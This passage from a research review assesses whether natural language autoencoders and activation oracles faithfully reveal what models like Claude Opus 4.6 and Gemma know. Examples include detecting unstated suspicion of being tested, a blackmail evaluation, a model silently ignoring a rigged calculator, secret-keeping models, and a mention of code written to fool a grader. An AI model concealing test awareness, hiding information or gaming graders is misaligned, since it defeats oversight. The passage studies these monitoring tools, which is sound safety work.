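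Claims about a text's theme (for example, that it concerns records of the Joseon dynasty) were right more often than claims about specific details, such as supposed quotations. Most false claims were related to the text. For example, the NLA named a well-known chronicle of the dynasty that the passage didn't mention. The paper describes the rate of false claims as substantial, and the rate stayed roughly flat throughout training even as reconstruction improved.

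They also looked for signs that a claim is true. They ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims in the final description were more likely to be true if they also appeared in earlier descriptions. Deleting a true claim from a description worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

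The researchers advise reading the descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur across tokens, and checking claims against the original text where possible. They followed this advice when Opus 4.6 ignored a faulty calculator. The right answer to a user's problem was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Some NLA descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. A separate method for tracing causes inside the model supported their account that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool.

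Repetition is useful evidence, but limited, because neighboring activations contain much of the same information and an NLA can easily make the same mistake several times in a row. Reading for themes doesn't help much with a set of known facts, because the facts are specific details, such as "pizza". An NLA that is right about themes and wrong about details would probably score poorly on Maria Silva, although these measurements only cover claims about the input text.

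Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to a comparison with behavior. The researchers wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested when it doesn't say so in writing. They sampled 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions suggested a test. This flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. It also flagged more than 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

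As with the any-of-32 rule for Patchscopes, rare mistakes add up. If each description independently had a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a false mention, the measure would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The researchers therefore use it only to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

On an evaluation that tests whether the model will resort to blackmail, the model wrote down its suspicion more often than the NLA's descriptions revealed it. By a behavioral standard, the NLA missed the suspicion when the model stated it but the descriptions didn't. Taking only 50 tokens from a response of several thousand explains some of these misses, but the descriptions didn't mention the suspicion even at tokens right next to where the model wrote it.

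Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also fine-tuned their NLA to answer questions. Simple rewordings of a question shifted the NLA's scores by about 10% in either direction, so experimenters should paraphrase the questions they give the activation reader as well as those they give the target model.

### Math answers without written steps

Researchers have also tested whether NLA descriptions reveal how a model reaches an answer without writing out steps. They gave open models about 900 competition math problems and had them answer immediately. An NLA described the activation at the last token before the answer, and a judge model graded the description. Because the model's answer is observable behavior, the first check is whether the description contains it.

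Gemma 3 27B got 45 of the 123 easiest problems right. The descriptions mentioned its answer in 84% of these cases, but singled it out from other candidates in only 42%. When Gemma was wrong, they mentioned its answer 47% of the time and never singled it out. The wrong answers are the better test, because a reader that recovers the problem from the activation can solve it without reading Gemma's answer, but is less likely to produce the same wrong answer. Some of the misses may not be reading errors, because the activations came from about two-thirds of the way through the model, where Gemma may not yet have computed an answer.

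The descriptions revealed even less about the reasoning. Only 16% of the descriptions before right answers even loosely resembled a chain of reasoning, and 1 of the 78 before wrong answers did. In one of the best cases, the problem was to find the slope of a line through two points, and the description contained the slope formula, the fraction 14/7 and the answer, 2.

Another description seemed to explain a mistake. The problem was to find the smallest *n* for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite (not prime). The answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a class of composite numbers whose smallest member is 561. When the researchers edited the mention out of the description and changed Gemma's activation to match, Gemma answered 6. But changes derived from unrelated problems also corrected wrong answers about 17% of the time, so the edit may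 have worked simply by disturbing the activation. Claude Opus also guessed the mistake easily without the description.

The NLAs' reconstructions may be too imprecise for this task. When the researchers varied the price in a problem about cans of soup, the average activation over all versions was closer to the real activation than the NLA's reconstruction was. This was true for all three models tested.

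An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B produced much more convincing reasoning. Given activations from the problem's text, it wrote fluent solutions that led to the right answer, but it did so about as often when Qwen3-8B had got the problem badly wrong. A correct solution is then an unsupported claim about what Qwen3-8B did. The oracle had probably recovered the problem from the activations by text inversion and solved it itself.

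### True descriptions against near copies

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether an NLA's reconstruction score can pick out true descriptions without testing behavior. Using a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, Denamganaï gave candidate descriptions to the reconstructor and ranked them by how close each resulting vector was to the real activation. This setup should favor the NLA, because the reconstructor learned to interpret these descriptions during training and the ranking uses the real activation, which a human reader never sees.

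For each of 40 conversations, he compared the NLA's description of an activation with eight descriptions of activations from other conversations. The right description won all 320 comparisons. He then had a language model write fluent alternatives that changed one, two or four claims but kept at least 96% of the words. One alternative, for example, changed "trademark" to "copyright". He counted only the alternatives that a judge model found had changed in meaning.

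| Competing description | Comparisons won by the original |
|---|---|
| Description of another conversation | 100% |
| Rival with one, two or four changed claims | 56–64% |
| Original with one word swapped mechanically | 48–51% |

When one claim was changed, the original won 60% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected from guessing (95% confidence interval 47% to 73%, 35 conversations). The reconstructor did no better than chance on mechanical swaps, so it may be responding slightly to the change in meaning, but the evidence for this is weak.

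Rewording a description worsened its score much more than making one of its claims false. Changing one claim increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees.

The experiment assumes that the NLA's original description is true, and Denamganaï acknowledges that he can't verify this. The assumption matters because Lek and colleagues found that the text failed to support more than 75% of the claims from each of the NLAs they checked. If an original claim is already false, replacing it with another false claim gives the reconstructor no true option to prefer. Suppose only a quarter of the original claims are true, and the reconstructor prefers the true version 90% of the time when there is one. It would then win:

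0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 60%

The result shows that the reconstruction score is a poor way to choose between two similar descriptions, whichever explanation is right. It doesn't prove that the score barely depends on whether a description is true.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give a conceptual reason to expect this. They imagine a description that says an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words may be enough to locate the activation, so the claim about the model's decision could be false without lowering the score, as long as its wording leads the reconstructor to a nearby vector.

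Editing an NLA description can change what a model does. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in a description and changed the activation to match, Opus 4.6 changed its planned rhyme about half the time. Šekrst and Geld argue that the evidence in such cases comes from the intervention and the model's response to it, not from the reconstruction score. I think this is right, so a high score can't replace a behavioral test.

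### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested readers against behavior on a much larger scale. Karvonen led the original work on activation oracles, and several of the others worked on the NLA paper, so the team had little reason to hope for the negative result it got.

The CHIVE system collects 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations. A language model looks through the responses for unexpected behavior. An agent then edits the prompt, collects another 30 responses and measures how much the behavior's frequency changes.

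In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain some code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. After the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had apparently caused the error.

Each test item is a claim that a certain edit would change the frequency of a behavior by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and drop claims that fall in between. The gap is useful because a difference between two groups of 30 responses can have a margin of error of about 25 points. They also repeat the edits and drop the roughly 10% of claims whose results don't replicate.

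A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, receives the conversation and the claim and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In some runs it can also call a tool that reads the target model's activations, up to five times. The tool is an activation oracle, an NLA, or a sparse autoencoder that lists the labeled features active at each token. The table gives the area under the ROC curve on 1,294 claims about Gemma for this predictor and two others.

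| Predictor | Conversation only | With oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools also didn't help when Qwen3-8B was the target. For Opus, allowing two or ten tool calls instead of five made no real difference.

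The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the NLA, Opus changed its answer on 16% of the claims where the edit mattered and 10% of those where it didn't, mostly to "no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on claims where the edit mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on claims where it didn't. The NLA therefore made Opus more likely to answer "no effect" but no better at telling the two kinds of claim apart.

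The NLA's descriptions could help or mislead Opus in individual cases. Gemma once recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The descriptions contained no sign that Gemma was aware of this limitation, and Opus correctly inferred that a reminder about what chatbots do wouldn't change the recommendation. In another case, Gemma filled in the streamer name "xqc" when calling a tool. It had copied the name from a different tool's default setting, but the descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and that changing the default would have no effect.

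The main problem seems to be that the descriptions rarely connect a cause with its effect. A judge model checked the NLA output for 479 claims where the edit changed the behavior, and found the cause stated explicitly for only three. The output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but Opus could already find those in the conversation.

CHIVE therefore tests whether a reader helps to predict behavior, not whether it correctly reports what a model knows, so its scores can't be converted into recall or precision. In the randomNum example, the NLA's output included a statement that the model was probably generating a number between min and max. That may accurately describe Gemma's activation, but it earns credit only if it improves the prediction about renaming the parameters. A reader could also correctly report that a model knows Maria Silva's favorite food without helping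 anyone predict which change to the prompt would make the model order something else.

The causes in CHIVE are also usually visible in the prompt, unlike a secret word, so a predictor without tools has a good chance of being right. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this difference is why similar tools did better on models trained to keep secrets.

In a blog post with the same title, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) argue that the tools can still be valuable. Most behaviors in CHIVE are simple, such as coding mistakes, and a model may more clearly represent sophisticated behavior, such as writing code to fool a grader. Investigators often want to know what a model believed at the time, which can matter even if it doesn't predict the effect of an edit. They can also focus on unusually specific or surprising outputs, which may be more informative than the average output that CHIVE measures.

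These are reasonable arguments that the tools might work elsewhere, but not evidence that they do. Karvonen and colleagues accept this and advise treating causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive. They also recommend that investigators separate what the tool revealed from what was already visible in the transcript.

Their paper also questions whether the tools are needed to generate hypotheses, a use that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues emphasize. The researchers took four behaviors explained in the NLA paper and asked two older Claude models to guess the causes from short descriptions. For every behavior, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of the samples. The test covered only four behaviors, and the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Still, it would make sense to ask a model for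 its best guesses before crediting an activation reader with a discovery.

### The rates side by side

The table collects the main results for activation readers. "Neither" means a result can't be used as recall or precision for facts the target model knows.

| Source | Target model | Reader | Source of the right answer | Result | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B trained on PersonaQA-Fantasy | LatentQA reader, Patchscopes | Biographies and the target's own completions | Right on 0% of the attributes of 72 people | Recall |
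| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B without that training | The same two kinds, trained on the biographies | Biographies the target had never seen | Matching claims on 12–50% of questions, by attribute and reader | Precision |
| Karvonen, Chua and colleagues | Open models and Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on shuffled biographies | Activation oracle | Biographies; the targets could state over 80% of the facts | Right on about 14% (open models) and 35% (Haiku) of the attributes of 100 people | Recall |
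| Karvonen, Chua and colleagues | Models trained to keep secrets | Activation oracle | Secrets that the models use in other tasks | Right in 21% (secret word), 59% (side constraint) and about 97% (gender) of attempts | Recall |
| *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* | Models with a secret word | Oracles trained on the original model or on one with the same secret | The word each model learned | Right in 94% and 35% of attempts | Recall |
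| Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp | Qwen3-8B with a secret word | Activation oracle | The word each model learned | Right in 41% of 6,000 cases | Recall; precision is 41–97%, depending on which answers count as claims |
| *Building Better Activation Oracles* | Models with a secret word | Activation oracle, keeping only repeated answers | The word each model learned | Right in 94.3% of the 19.4% of items kept | Precision, but with no absent items |
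| *Building Better Activation Oracles* | Qwen models | Activation oracle | Different for each of AObench's eleven tests | Average score of 0.435 | Neither |
| Jakkli and colleagues | Qwen3 | Activation oracle | Text of the puzzle | Reports missing information in 78% of incomplete and 59% of complete puzzles | Neither |
| Lek and colleagues | Models with published NLAs | Four NLAs | Input text | No support for over 75% of claims | Neither; precision about the text |
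| Dingeto | Pythia-160M with and without RECAP | NLA | Words in the input text | 44% and 6% of stated words correct; 29% and 7% of target words found | Neither; both measures apply to the text |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | NLA | Assumption that coding sessions don't look like tests | Flags 2 of 50 sessions | Precision, loosely |
| Math problems without written steps | Gemma 3 27B | NLA | The model's own answer | Mentions 84% of 45 right and 47% of 78 wrong answers | Recall of the answer, not of stored facts |
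| Denamganaï | Qwen2.5-7B | NLA's reconstructor | Assumption that the unedited description is true | Prefers it in 56–64% of comparisons with rivals | Neither |
| Karvonen, Ong and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | Oracle, NLA or sparse autoencoder, used by Claude Opus 4.8 | Measured effects of prompt edits | Area under the curve of 0.808–0.812 on 1,294 claims, against 0.814 without a tool | Neither |

Averaging these results would not give a general error rate for activation readers, because the tests use different denominators (people's attributes, single claims, whole transcripts and pairs of descriptions). Whether a high figure is good also depends on the row. For example, naming 45% of the facts is a success if the target model knows them, but a failure if only the reader does.

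Chance levels also differ. Naming a secret word in free text 21% of the time beats guessing by far more than winning 60% of comparisons between two descriptions, where guessing would win half. The oracle's three scores on secret-keeping models average 59%, but this overstates how often it finds the secret, because guessing inflates the gender score and text inversion may inflate the score for side constraints.

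The results aren't independent either. Several rows use models with a secret word, so a peculiarity of those models would affect all of them.
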